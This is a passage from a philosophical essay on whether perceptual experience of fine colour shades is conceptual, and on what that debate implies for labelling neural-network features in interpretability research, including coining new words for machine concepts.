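McDowell thought that, besides pointing, the customer must be able to keep the shade in mind after the chip has gone, if only briefly. His example is someone who remembers the colour of a rose and would like her walls painted that shade. She has the demonstrative concept only while she still has the shade itself in mind, whereas she could think "the shade of the rose I saw on Tuesday" even after forgetting what it looked like.

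Peacocke objected that demonstrative concepts are too specific. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are three different concepts, yet a person looking at a scarf doesn't have three different experiences of its colour, and there is no reason to choose one of the concepts over the others. Sean Kelly found this unconvincing in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* (1998). A painter who knows the word "scarlet" may see the scarf differently from someone who knows only "red". But if both have the same experience, the conceptualist can describe it as "that shade".

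Kelly thought instead that demonstrative concepts were too coarse. Part of a white office wall may be in the sun and part in the shade. The two parts look different, but the wall still looks the same white all over, so "that colour" picks out the same white in both. Peacocke agrees with Kelly that perception has nonconceptual content, but he answered that concepts of lighting could capture the difference. Kelly had anticipated this kind of answer, and doubted that anyone could list all the features of a scene that affect how a colour looks. That doubt isn't decisive, since a person might have a concept for each feature that affects her experience even if nobody could list them in advance.

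### Whether a concept must outlast the sample

In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001), Kelly used McDowell's own requirement to argue against him. To have a demonstrative concept of something, a person must be able to identify it consistently when it appears again. Kelly called this the *re-identification condition*.

Kelly supports the condition with a thought experiment. A man can see that a triangle on his left differs from a square on his right. The experimenter then shows him the triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on his left. He answers yes five times and no five times. Kelly concludes that the man could tell the shapes apart but never had the concept "that shape".

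The same thing could happen with colours. A woman consistently sees a difference between two similar greens, but when she sees one of them ten times in a row, she can't say whether it is the one that was on her left. Kelly thinks this often happens. Someone who chooses between two similar paint chips and then drops both may have trouble telling which one they chose. The woman's experience distinguishes the greens, yet by McDowell's standard she has no demonstrative concept of either.

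Abath defends McDowell by distinguishing long-term from short-term memory. Raffman's stored categories belong to long-term memory, but McDowell only needs a shade to be remembered for a moment, which short-term memory might allow. Abath's evidence is that most listeners can easily tell whether two tones are the same or a semitone apart, even with six seconds of silence between them.

But the result doesn't show that the finest distinctions last for six seconds, because a semitone is the interval between neighbouring keys on a piano and people can hear much smaller differences. It also doesn't show that colours behave like tones. The evidence that Papineau and Mandik cite suggests that people lose fine differences of colour as soon as the samples appear one after the other. Abath acknowledges that only an experiment designed to test the prediction about colour could confirm it.

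Even a result in McDowell's favour might not be enough, because he holds that experience *must* be conceptual. Kelly argues that seeing a shade doesn't guarantee any memory of it. We can imagine someone who sees the shade clearly but can't recognise it afterwards, however short the delay.

The alternative is to give up the condition. Bill Brewer revised it in 2005, and Philippe Chuard argued in 2006 that no version of it is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. Mandik quotes Chuard's example of a woman with amnesia who has forgotten her own past but kept her general knowledge. She can still identify triangles, so it would be odd to deny that she has the concept of a triangle, even though she can't recognise one as the shape she saw earlier.

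The example is less helpful for "that shade" than for "triangle", as we can see by listing the abilities separately:

| Ability | Woman with amnesia, "triangle" | Customer who drops the chips, "that shade" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the concept while the sample is in view | Yes | Yes |
| Apply it correctly to a later sample | Yes | No |
| Recognise the later sample as having the property seen before | No | No |

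The woman with amnesia shows that a person can have a concept without the last ability. The customer lacks that ability too, but she also can't apply her concept again, and someone could reasonably treat being able to apply a concept again as the minimum for having it.

Kelly himself gives another reason to doubt the condition. While a person looks at a shade of red, she can think that it is darker than one kind of apple and lighter than Burgundy wine. She can combine "that shade" with many other concepts, which is a common test of whether something is a concept. It isn't obvious why her thought should depend on what she will remember in a minute. Kelly still favours the condition because of the man with the triangle. Eva Schmidt, in *Conceptualism Can't Account for the Phenomenology of Hallucination*, argues against conceptualism but rejects the condition, since she thinks people have some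 concepts only while they are in a particular perceptual situation.

### Whether the experience comes before the pointing

Richard Heck raised a different problem in 2000. A person can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If seeing it explains how she comes to have the concept, then seeing it can't require the concept. This *priority argument* applies however long the concept lasts, so the dispute over memory doesn't affect it.

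Brewer replies that having the experience just is entertaining a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither comes before the other. On this view, the experience doesn't cause her to have the concept, just as having three straight sides doesn't cause a figure to be a triangle.

This removes the circle, but it gives up an attractive explanation of how people learn concepts. A child presumably learns "red" by seeing red things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that if nonconceptual perception plays no essential part in such learning, implausibly many concepts must be innate. A conceptualist could answer that the child's early experiences contain only demonstrative concepts such as "that shade", which she uses to learn "red". This answer works only if a child can have demonstrative concepts before she has any general ones.

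### A shade that nothing has

Heck's other objection is about illusions. Bengson, Grube and Korman (2011), in *A New Framework for Conceptualism*, reconstruct it with an object that is really yellow-13 but looks red-27. Nothing in the world is red-27, and the person looking at the object has never seen that shade before. If she thinks "that shade", something must determine that she means red-27:

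1. The object's real colour can't determine this, because "that shade" would then mean yellow-13 and her experience would be accurate.
2. The content of her experience can't determine it, because the concept is part of that content and can't fix its own meaning.
3. Nothing else could determine it.
4. Therefore "that shade" refers to nothing, and she has no demonstrative concept of red-27.

If her experience nevertheless represents red-27, the demonstrative strategy fails.

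Brewer replied that the concept doesn't refer to yellow-13, because the illusion wouldn't let the person keep track of that shade as the viewing conditions changed. Bengson and colleagues object that this explains why her experience fails to represent yellow-13, but not how it represents red-27.

Their own answer is that something else could determine the reference. They distinguish *experience*, which represents something as having a property and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, from *awareness*, which is a conscious relation to the property. Someone who closes her eyes may be aware of black without seeming to see anything black. Similarly, the person looking at the yellow object is aware of red-27, and this awareness gives her the concept "that shade", which then forms part of her experience.

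People do seem able to refer to colours that the object in front of them doesn't have. A shopper might look at a shirt under fluorescent light and think that she loves that colour, then realise in daylight that the shirt isn't that colour. This realisation makes sense only if "that colour" meant the colour the shirt had appeared to be.

The conceptualist can also use awareness to answer the priority argument, since a person can be aware of a shade before she has a concept of it. But this answer creates a problem for the conceptualist, because awareness is a conscious state that doesn't require concepts, and it contains all the detail Evans described. Schmidt considers a similar move in the case of someone who hallucinates a teal dress in a dark room. If teal itself gives the hallucination its look, although nothing there is teal, Schmidt thinks the conceptualist has accepted nonconceptual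 content after all.

Bengson and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't represent anything as being the case. Conceptualism, as they define it, covers only states that can justify beliefs, which awareness can't do. This makes their position consistent but concedes a good deal to Evans. His claim that people consciously take in more shades than they have concepts for could be true of awareness, even if everything Bengson and colleagues call experience is conceptual.

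### Whether seeing a difference takes two exact shades

Mandik and Papineau question whether someone who can tell two shades apart must represent each of them exactly. A balance can show that one bag of flour is a gram heavier than another without giving the weight of either. Likewise, the customer may see that one red is darker than the other without her experience specifying the exact shade of either.

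On Papineau's view, conscious colour vision combines two kinds of state. A *categorical* state responds to a single surface and classes it as, say, orange or olive green. A *relational* state responds to two adjacent surfaces and registers that they differ, and perhaps also that one is redder or brighter. Papineau supposes, for illustration, that people have about a hundred categorical responses. If they can tell apart a million surfaces, each response covers 10,000 of them on average.

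Shades of orange can be numbered in a series so that each is just noticeably different from the next. On this account, looking at orange-23 beside orange-24 could be exactly like looking at orange-27 beside orange-28. Both pairs produce the same categorical response, "orange", and they may produce the same relational one, such as "slightly redder on the left". On the usual view, the two pairs must look different, because each shade has its own look.

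Papineau accepts that the brain receives more detailed information, which it must use to compare surfaces, but he thinks it discards this information before producing the conscious result. If so, people do badly with successive samples partly because they forget, but also because their experience of a single sample was never very specific.

Mandik reaches a similar view using *comparative concepts*, such as "darker than". In his first version, a chip seen alone looks light blue, while two similar chips seen together look like two light blues, one darker than the other. A person who sees the chips at different times applies the same concept, "light blue", to both and so can't tell them apart. A colour's appearance is well known to depend on its surroundings, so a chip can look different when seen beside another.

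Mandik then describes an experiment that this version can't explain. Each display contains two chips, and the viewer has to say whether the one on the right is the same as before. Because there is always a second chip for comparison, a viewer's failure can't be due to a change from seeing a chip alone to seeing it beside another.

In a series of three shades, A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. If shades look the same because a person applies the same concept to them, then A and C should share a concept too, even though they look different.

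In his final version, Mandik says the experience leaves the exact shades open. Its content is something like "there is a shade of light blue on the left, and it is darker than the shade on the right". He compares this to hearing a man's voice in the next room. The listener believes that some particular man is there, but she may not believe of any particular man that he is the one. This version also explains why people who see two samples in succession are often unsure whether they match. If both had looked the same, we would expect people to say so confidently.

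Other visual effects suggest that vision can register a difference between two colours without registering the exact shade of each. *Fine-Grained Colour Discrimination without Fine-Grained Colour* (2015) appeals to the Cornsweet illusion, in which two areas of the same grey look different because of a narrow gradient at the border between them.

Raffman had already objected that experience doesn't *feel* inexact. People have an exact concept of some colours, such as a yellow that is neither reddish nor greenish, but only a rough concept of most others, such as a dark reddish orange. If experience were only as specific as their concepts, the pure yellow should look more specific than the orange, but it doesn't. Mandik replies that people notice no difference because they don't apply a concept of specificity to what they see. This answers the objection, but it also means that we can't learn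 much from introspection about how specific experience is.

Schmidt asks what seeing a shade alone has in common with seeing it beside another shade. If comparative concepts explain the second experience, some other concept must explain the first, even though the shade seems to look the same in both. Rocco Gennaro, who defends conceptualism, replies that the shade may not look quite the same. A person might see red-27 only as a dark red when it is alone, and see it more precisely when it is beside red-28.

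Kelly had considered whether the woman with the two greens has a single experience of "that difference" instead of an experience of each green. He said he wasn't sure how to answer this, but suggested repeating his argument with differences in place of shades. Someone might see that the difference between one pair of greens is unlike the difference between another pair, yet be unable to recognise either difference later. Mandik could reply that this is again a comparison, and that the experience needn't specify either difference exactly.

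### Two meanings of "nonconceptual"

Suppose a toddler and a painter both see a scarf as red-27. The painter also believes that it is red-27, but the toddler has no concept of that shade. This shows that seeing doesn't require the concepts that believing requires, a view called *state nonconceptualism*. It doesn't yet show *content nonconceptualism*, the further claim that what the toddler sees differs in kind from what the painter believes.

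Heck drew this distinction in 2000, and Alex Byrne and Jeff Speaks, among others, have since used it to criticise the argument about shades. The argument shows at most that a person can be in a perceptual state without having certain concepts, but its proponents usually conclude that perception has a special kind of content. Some philosophers, however, identify a content with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. On that view, the toddler's experience and the painter's belief have the same content, the set of situations in which the scarf is red-27. It is also natural to say that people often believe exactly what they see, which is easy to explain if an experience and a belief can share a content.

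José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2007 that state nonconceptualism can't be defended on its own, because it doesn't explain why belief requires concepts when perception doesn't. A difference in content would explain this. The two states also have different jobs, since beliefs guide reasoning that uses concepts, but Bermúdez would still ask why one job requires concepts and the other doesn't. The way perception feels doesn't explain the difference either, because it is unclear why a state with no sensory feel should need concepts.

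Josefa Toribio offered a more direct argument in 2008. A description of what a creature perceives should be faithful to how the creature itself takes the world to be, which depends on its mental abilities. If the toddler has no concept of red-27, we can't faithfully describe her experience with a content built from that concept. So a perceptual state that doesn't require concepts must have nonconceptual content.

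The Stanford Encyclopedia says there is good reason to think that the distinction collapses, but Schmidt finds the arguments for this not fully convincing. Toribio's argument depends heavily on the demand for faithfulness. Anyone who identifies contents with sets of possible situations already rejects that demand, because few people think about the world in such terms. Bermúdez's argument is harder to avoid in this way, but it shows only that a difference in content would be a good explanation, not that it is the only possible one. In 2007, Heck instead reworked the argument about shades to be directly about content.

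Settegast (2023) defends McDowell by proposing that perception and thought can have the same content but present it in different ways. Language carries the content in thought, while the sensory character of the experience carries it in perception. The customer's experience may then have conceptual content as specific as red-27 even if she has no word for that shade. This would explain why a chip looks more detailed than any description of it. But someone who accepts the re-identification condition will still ask whether she can use that content in thought once the chip is gone.

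### What remains disputed

Conceptualists would not prove their view by showing that people have a concept for every shade they see. Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez have pointed out that people might have these concepts without needing them to see the shades. Abath accepts this limit on his own defence of McDowell.

McDowell's main reason for conceptualism is therefore a separate one, about justification. Seeing a red mug gives a person a reason to believe that the mug is red, and McDowell holds that only a state with conceptual content can provide such a reason. Heck replies that nonconceptual content can also support a belief or make it more probable. Peacocke argues that part of having the concept "square" is linking it to a certain nonconceptual way that things look, so when something looks that way, a person has a reason to judge that it is square. Brewer objects that this doesn't explain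 how a person can recognize that look *as* a reason.

Peacocke came to think that infants and animals provide a better argument for nonconceptual perception than shades do. Infants and animals seem to see a brown tree among green grass much as adults do, but they lack the concepts to describe it. If adults share this way of seeing, at least part of their perception must be nonconceptual too. Kelly noted in 1998 that someone who starts from McDowell's view of reasons can reject this argument by crediting animals with concepts or by denying that their perception is like ours. Bengson and colleagues think such creatures can still be aware of colours and shapes, even if they have no experiences in the sense Bengson and colleagues give the word.

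It also remains unclear how many different colour experiences people can have. If people can tell apart two shades shown together, that doesn't prove that each shade had its own exact look, because they can compare the two. Showing the shades at different times makes people rely on memory, so a failure to tell them apart doesn't prove that they looked the same. Papineau thinks the number depends on how the brain is organised and may differ between a painter and other people. He also thinks that neither such experiments nor introspection can easily reveal it.

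## Whether the argument applies to neural networks

The argument about shades concerns what a subject can represent with its own concepts, but interpretability depends on what an observer can state. The customer in the paint shop both sees the two reds and has to find concepts for them. In interpretability, the network has the activation, while a person or a labelling model writes the description. The complaint that labels are too coarse could therefore mean that the network lacks a concept as fine as its feature, or that whoever writes the label lacks one.

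Either party might have a concept that the other lacks:

| Who has the concept | Possible case |
| --- | --- |
| Network and readers | Plural noun |
| Readers only | The number of characters since the last line break, if the network can use the count only to place the next one |
| Network only | A chess concept in AlphaZero, before the grandmasters learned it |
| Neither | A chemical structure unknown to science, if a protein model responds to it but can do nothing else with it |

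These cases assume that having a concept requires more than having a feature, but not everyone uses the word "concept" that way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that networks develop their own concepts during training, and gives the example of networks that learned to represent fur and car windows because this helped them classify animals and cars. If any useful learned representation counts as a concept, a network's concepts are by definition as fine-grained as its features, and the only remaining question is the one about readers.

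It is also unclear what makes an activation represent one thing and not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes theories that explain this by inputs, by outputs, or by a match in structure between internal activity and something outside the network. For a feature that is active on apostrophes and raises the chance of an "s", a theory based on inputs suggests the content "apostrophe", while one based on outputs suggests "an s comes next". Neither theory requires anyone to have designed the network to represent that content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people are neural networks too, and that philosophers already have tools for finding content in systems whose designers didn't put it there.

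### What a label drops

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a distinction in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that helps describe what a label leaves out. A signal carries a piece of information in *digital form* if it carries no more specific information about the same matter, and in *analogue form* if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analogue form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup has. A signal can be analogue in this sense even if the extra detail comes in separate steps rather than varying continuously.

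In the toy network with arrows for French, dogs and contracts, a French text about a dog gives the activation (0.5, 0.87). This activation carries, in analogue form, the information that the text is French. The label "French" carries the same information in digital form, but leaves out the dog and the strength of each feature. A longer description, such as "French, strength 1, and a dog, strength 1", could restore them.

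A label can also omit part of what a single feature represents. A feature for plural nouns in algebra carries, in analogue form, the information that a word is a plural noun, because it also carries the information that the text is algebra. The label "plural nouns" omits the algebra. A longer label would fix this too, but another feature might carry detail that readers have no concept for. The fact that labels omit strengths and neighbours is not evidence of such detail, so a test of the claim about concepts has to look at detail within the feature.

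Dropping detail isn't always a fault. In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, Dretske's 1983 summary of his book of the same name, perception codes information in analogue form, and conceptual centres then select from it. Recognising a duck as a duck, unlike just seeing it, puts the information that it is a duck in digital form. On this account, having the concept partly means being able to ignore how one duck differs from another.

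Neural networks also drop detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters on a line, but many different counts lead to the same choice of whether to break the line. Dropping detail can't be enough for a concept, because a thermostat also turns many temperatures into one of two outputs.

### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement, the *Generality Constraint*. If someone can think that the rose is red and that the wall is white, she must also be able to think that the wall is red. More generally, anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every object *b* she can think about.

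In 2012, Jacob Beck used the constraint to argue that some mental states are nonconceptual. His example was the analogue magnitude system, which people and many animals use to estimate numbers. *Architecture of higher thought* (2020) explains that this system can tell two groups apart only if the ratio of the larger to the smaller is high enough, and cites Beck on how limited its computations are.

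Suppose a pigeon can compare two numbers of pecks only when the smaller is at most 90% of the larger. It can represent that 40 is fewer than 50, and that 38 is fewer than 47. It can't represent that 38 is fewer than 40, although it represents 38, 40 and "fewer than" in the other two comparisons. If those representations were concepts, the pigeon should be able to recombine them.

The pigeon might have the concepts but make noisy estimates, much as a tired person can misjudge a sum. Beck's argument therefore works only if the limit comes from how the pigeon represents numbers, not from interference with a more exact representation. Either way, readers can easily understand what the pigeon represents, so its states may be nonconceptual for the pigeon and still be easy for an observer to put into words.

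A similar test for a network has to check more than whether two features are active together. "The cube is red and the sphere is blue" would activate the same four features as "The cube is blue and the sphere is red". If one activation simply added up the four arrows, it would be identical for both sentences, and the network could not tell from it which object was red. A better test might go like this:

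1. Choose ten objects and ten colours for which the network seems to have features, which gives 100 combinations.
2. Write a text for each combination, including rare ones such as a purple banana, and put a second object of another colour in every text.
3. Ask questions that depend on the combination, such as which object is purple.
4. Replace the direction for purple with the one for green at the banana, and see whether the answers about the banana change while those about the other object stay the same.

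The question in step 3 tests the network, and the replacement in step 4 tests whether this particular direction is responsible for the result. Earlier experiments cover only parts of this procedure. Meng and colleagues inserted directions for love and coffee and got "love of coffee", but they tested a model trained to write labels, and only on a few combinations.

A failure could also come from the dictionary rather than the network. The "starts with S" entry that Chanin and colleagues studied would fail the test for "short", although the network might pass. An entry for "blue square" has the opposite fault, because its "blue" can't be combined with "circle". Applying the Generality Constraint to networks therefore requires first deciding which units to test.

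### A level below concepts

Philosophers and cognitive scientists discussed similar questions about much smaller networks in the 1980s, under the name *connectionism*. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky placed the activity of a network's units at a "subconceptual" level. In his account, the concepts people use to describe a task correspond to patterns of activity over many units. Rules stated in those concepts are roughly right, but the exact laws describe how the units interact.

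Smolensky illustrated this with a cup of coffee. Subtracting the pattern of activity for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee only as it is in a cup, with units for things like brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves a different one. On this view, the network has a family of related patterns for coffee, and no single one appears in every context. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is used to find directions that stay the same across contexts.

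If Smolensky was right, a label like "coffee" will always be approximate. But ordinary English can still describe some features that are below the level of the concepts people normally use for a task, such as "brown liquid touching porcelain."

Adrian Cussins linked connectionist networks to nonconceptual content in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained the nonconceptual content of experience in terms of abilities, and thought that a connectionist network was its natural counterpart inside the head. On his account, concepts could develop from abilities as these came to depend less on the situation. For example, a newcomer may at first be able to find the station only from her house. As she learns to reach it from more places, her grasp of where it is depends less on where she is, until she can think about the station's location as such.

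This would make having a concept a matter of degree. A network that handled "purple" correctly for nine of the ten objects would be closer to having the concept than one that did so for six. This also suggests studying how a feature's uses spread during training, not only the finished network.

### Early vision

The human states that most resemble activations may be *subpersonal* states rather than experiences. Philosophers call a state subpersonal if it belongs to a part of a person's mind and not to the person. Early vision, for instance, works out depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, called binocular disparities. Most people see depth without being aware of these disparities or having the concept of them.

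A description of someone's belief should use only concepts that the person has, because it should capture how that person takes the world to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the *conceptual constraint*. It is much less clear why the constraint should apply to a stage of early vision, which doesn't take the world to be any way. A conceptualist like McDowell can therefore accept that early vision has nonconceptual content and still deny that experience does. *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2025) locates such content in visual processing that is sealed off from the rest of the mind.

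Whether a subpersonal state is nonconceptual doesn't depend on how fine-grained its content is. A state that represented only "brighter on the left" would be just as nonconceptual as one that represented an exact shade, because neither state's content depends on the person's concepts. Vision scientists can state the content of both.

Activations in one layer of a network seem to be subpersonal states, because they are steps in a calculation. If so, they can have nonconceptual content whether or not the argument about shades succeeds, but that is no reason to expect that people can't describe them. The argument about shades would apply more directly if the network as a whole were a subject to which things looked a certain way, but that is a much larger assumption.

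The question is harder still if the network has no concepts. Peacocke argued in 1992 that a creature can't represent the world nonconceptually unless it also has some concepts. On this view, we couldn't treat a network as having rich nonconceptual content but no capacity for thought. Bermúdez replied in 1994 that creatures without language can have such content without concepts, and by 2002 Peacocke had changed his mind.

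### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, offer an account of why experience is hard to put into words that makes no use of concepts. They measure the richness of a state X by its entropy H(X), the average number of bits needed to specify it. The ineffability of X, given a report Y, is the number of bits still missing after the report:

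H(X | Y) = H(X) − I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that the report supplies about the state.

In their model, brain activity moves through a series of states and settles near an *attractor*, a stable pattern that many different paths lead to. Only the attractor reaches the processes that produce speech. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely paths, with four leading to each attractor, and one word for every two attractors:

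| Stage | Possibilities | Bits | Bits lost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Attractor | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Word | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The information lost at the attractor doesn't depend on these numbers. The path X determines the attractor A, so H(X) = H(A) + H(X | A). Since several paths end at the same attractor, H(X | A) is above zero, and the attractor carries less information than the path. Later stages can't recover the lost information. Ji and colleagues expect a report to lose information even if experience consists only of the attractor. For example, "a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour and pose.

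*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) similarly traces the feeling of ineffability to compression. According to the paper, the optic nerve carries tens of megabits per second, while conscious report is limited to a few hundred bits per second.

Neither account shows that people lack concepts for what they can't report. Ji and colleagues discuss George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which people briefly saw an array of letters. Their sensory memory held information about the whole array, but they could report only about four letters, even though they had a concept for every letter.

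Entropy also doesn't measure understanding, which matters for labels. Ji and colleagues imagine that Bob thinks about Beethoven whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis. Bob's thought identifies Alice's, so the conditional entropy is low, but he hasn't understood her. A serial number likewise identifies a feature without explaining it. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces Alice's state when given Bob's. They also prove a result linking greater differences between two people's brains to greater ineffability.

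On this measure, how well a text describes an activation depends heavily on who reads it. Anyone who has the network's weights and the input text can run a short program to compute the activation exactly, so for them the input text describes it almost perfectly. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder is close to that position because it starts as a copy of the network, but a human reader is not. An activation could be easy to convey to the copy but hard to convey to a person, so the copy's success would be little evidence that a person could understand the activation.

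Researchers have one advantage over Bob, though. Alice can report only what survives in her attractor, whereas researchers can save the entire activation and go back to it as often as they like, so they lose information only when they describe it.

### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues for a version of *holism*, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Word2vec, a small language model from 2013, gives each word a position in a space of a few hundred dimensions. The dimensions have no obvious meaning, but words with similar meanings are close together. Researchers commonly treat two such models as representing a word alike if its nearest neighbours are the same in both. A dictionary of labelled features, by contrast, looks like a list of independent meanings.

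Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival view, in which meanings are made up of features. "King" might consist of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that dictionary entries can add up to an activation without being parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical and we could rebuild words by combining them, but no column would be part of a word's meaning.

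The entries don't look much like parts of meanings either. Grindrod looked up the word "growing", from the phrase "growing grim" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, in the 4,096-entry dictionary by Bricken and colleagues. Four entries were noticeably active. The entry for "grow" was at 45% of its maximum, and the others were for words that predict "me" or "myself" (15%), words ending in "-ing" (12%) and verbs to do with the body (8%). The "grow" entry supplies nearly all of the meaning, and the rest mostly concern grammar and context. A random sample from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B included entries for air conditioning systems and the keyword "namespace" in computer code, which are unlikely to be parts of other meanings.

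Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on a par with words, and belong in the same web of relations. If so, a label can fit every example and still mislead, because readers may assume that the feature has the same neighbours as the label has in English. A reader who sees "roots" in a label might expect the feature to be close to ones for stems and soil, when its neighbours in the network are features for polynomials and integers. Labelling systems could check for this by comparing a feature's nearest neighbours with those that its label suggests. However, the neighbours depend on the dictionary of features being used. A San Francisco feature has very different neighbours when the dictionary contains eleven San Francisco features.

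The web also needs separate features to connect, but Grindrod notes that there is always another direction between any two, so there could be infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful should lie between the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete. This seems right for people, but it is wrong for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a mixture of two neighbouring entries represents a count in between. Grindrod allows some exceptions, such as how tall someone has to be to count as "tall", but it is an open question how many features are discrete, like those for people, and how many are continuous, like the counts.

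### Learning from words

A language model learns from text, and people wrote most of that text using their own words and concepts. It might seem to follow that the model can't draw finer distinctions than language does. (The objection doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing, or to networks trained only on images.)

If "language" means single words, composition is an adequate reply, because a model that can build a concept from a description isn't limited to concepts that have a word. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". The model gave the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24. Scrambling the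 word order of the descriptions changed its predictions, so it wasn't responding only to which words they contained.

The model's answer also depended on the examples in the prompt. When the only example paired the description with a meaningless symbol, the model repeated the symbol. As Xu and colleagues added correct examples for other objects, the model more often gave the right word instead.

The objection is harder to answer if "language" includes everything that people could say. But it then requires that some writer had a concept for every distinction in the text, and text also contains patterns that its writers never thought about. English speakers write "big red bus" and hardly ever "red big bus", though few of them could state a rule for the order of adjectives. Essays contain clues to their writers' native languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to track character counts that nobody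 had written down. So a model can pick up distinctions that writers made without having concepts for them.

Still, people have found words for all three of these patterns. The patterns show that a model can have features its sources didn't have in mind, but not whether it can have features people could never understand. For everyday objects and common words, the evidence suggests that models' representations closely match people's. Xu and colleagues found that similarities between the model's representations had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. But they started from concepts that already have names, so their method could not have found any without names.

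## New words, examples and the teaching of machine concepts

If a network has a concept that people lack, they will not have a word for it. They would have to coin one, learn the concept from examples, or do both.

### The case for coining words

Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining words in the position paper that calls AlphaZero's chess concepts alien but learnable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

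1. Humans and machines have different concepts. Even where they seem to share one, such as positive sentiment, the two versions differ in detail.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine are both forms of communication. People have to learn the machine's concepts and convey their own.
3. Communicating about a concept is much easier with a short expression that combines with other words.
4. Existing words don't provide such an expression for a machine's concept, and borrowing the nearest one suggests a match that may not exist.
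5. People should therefore coin new words.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and they illustrate this more than they argue for it. One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. They suggest that the move came from a general pattern that no human had thought of. It might instead have come from calculating further ahead with familiar concepts, and one move isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

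Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. But failing to find a human concept in a layer doesn't show that the layer contains a different concept. Layers near the end of the network are used to choose a move, and they may have dropped information that was no longer needed for that.

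The warning about borrowed words is more convincing. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that was a fairly good guide to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A serial number would remind them just as well, and readers couldn't learn what the difference is from either name.

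### Longer descriptions in place of new words

The most obvious objection is that people don't need new words, since they can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

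In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) say that a new term is worth having if defining it and then using it takes less in total than saying the same things without it. Measured in words, a 12-word description that people need 20 times takes 240 words to repeat, but only 12 + 20 = 32 if they define a new word once and then use it. Even with two uses, the new word reduces the total from 24 words to 14. This count leaves out the effort of learning and remembering the word, which presumably explains why there is no word for plural nouns in algebra.

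Cao and Yang add the stricter condition that the term should make it practical to solve some problems that previously took too many resources. Labels have a similar limit. "Known reward model biases" is too long for a three-word label, but a single word for such biases would fit and leave room for two more. Whether any short phrase can describe a feature therefore depends partly on which words people have coined.

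The reply is a good defence of new words as a convenience, but it doesn't show that people can't understand AI without them, which is the claim in the paper's title. Coining a word can't teach a concept. Somebody has to explain the word, and if existing words are enough to explain it, they were enough to express the concept. If they aren't, people must learn the concept from examples or practice. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They suggest starting with concepts just beyond what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

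### Whether scale will close the gap

Another objection is that the difference between human and machine concepts will disappear by itself. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and computer code. If larger models keep becoming more like people, a special vocabulary may soon be unnecessary.

Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer, and nobody understands why. And machines that outperform people, such as AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold, should widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what these machines do.

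Neither reason is decisive. An erratic response to one word may be an error that better training removes, and a program can outperform people by calculating faster with human concepts. But the objection isn't convincing for every concept. Convergence is plausible for concepts that people write about, since language models learn from human writing, and Xu and colleagues found a close match for everyday objects. AlphaZero, however, learned chess by playing against itself, so there is no particular reason to expect a larger version to adopt the concepts in chess books.

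### Training a new word

Language models tend to handle newly coined words poorly when those words were absent from their training data. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average.

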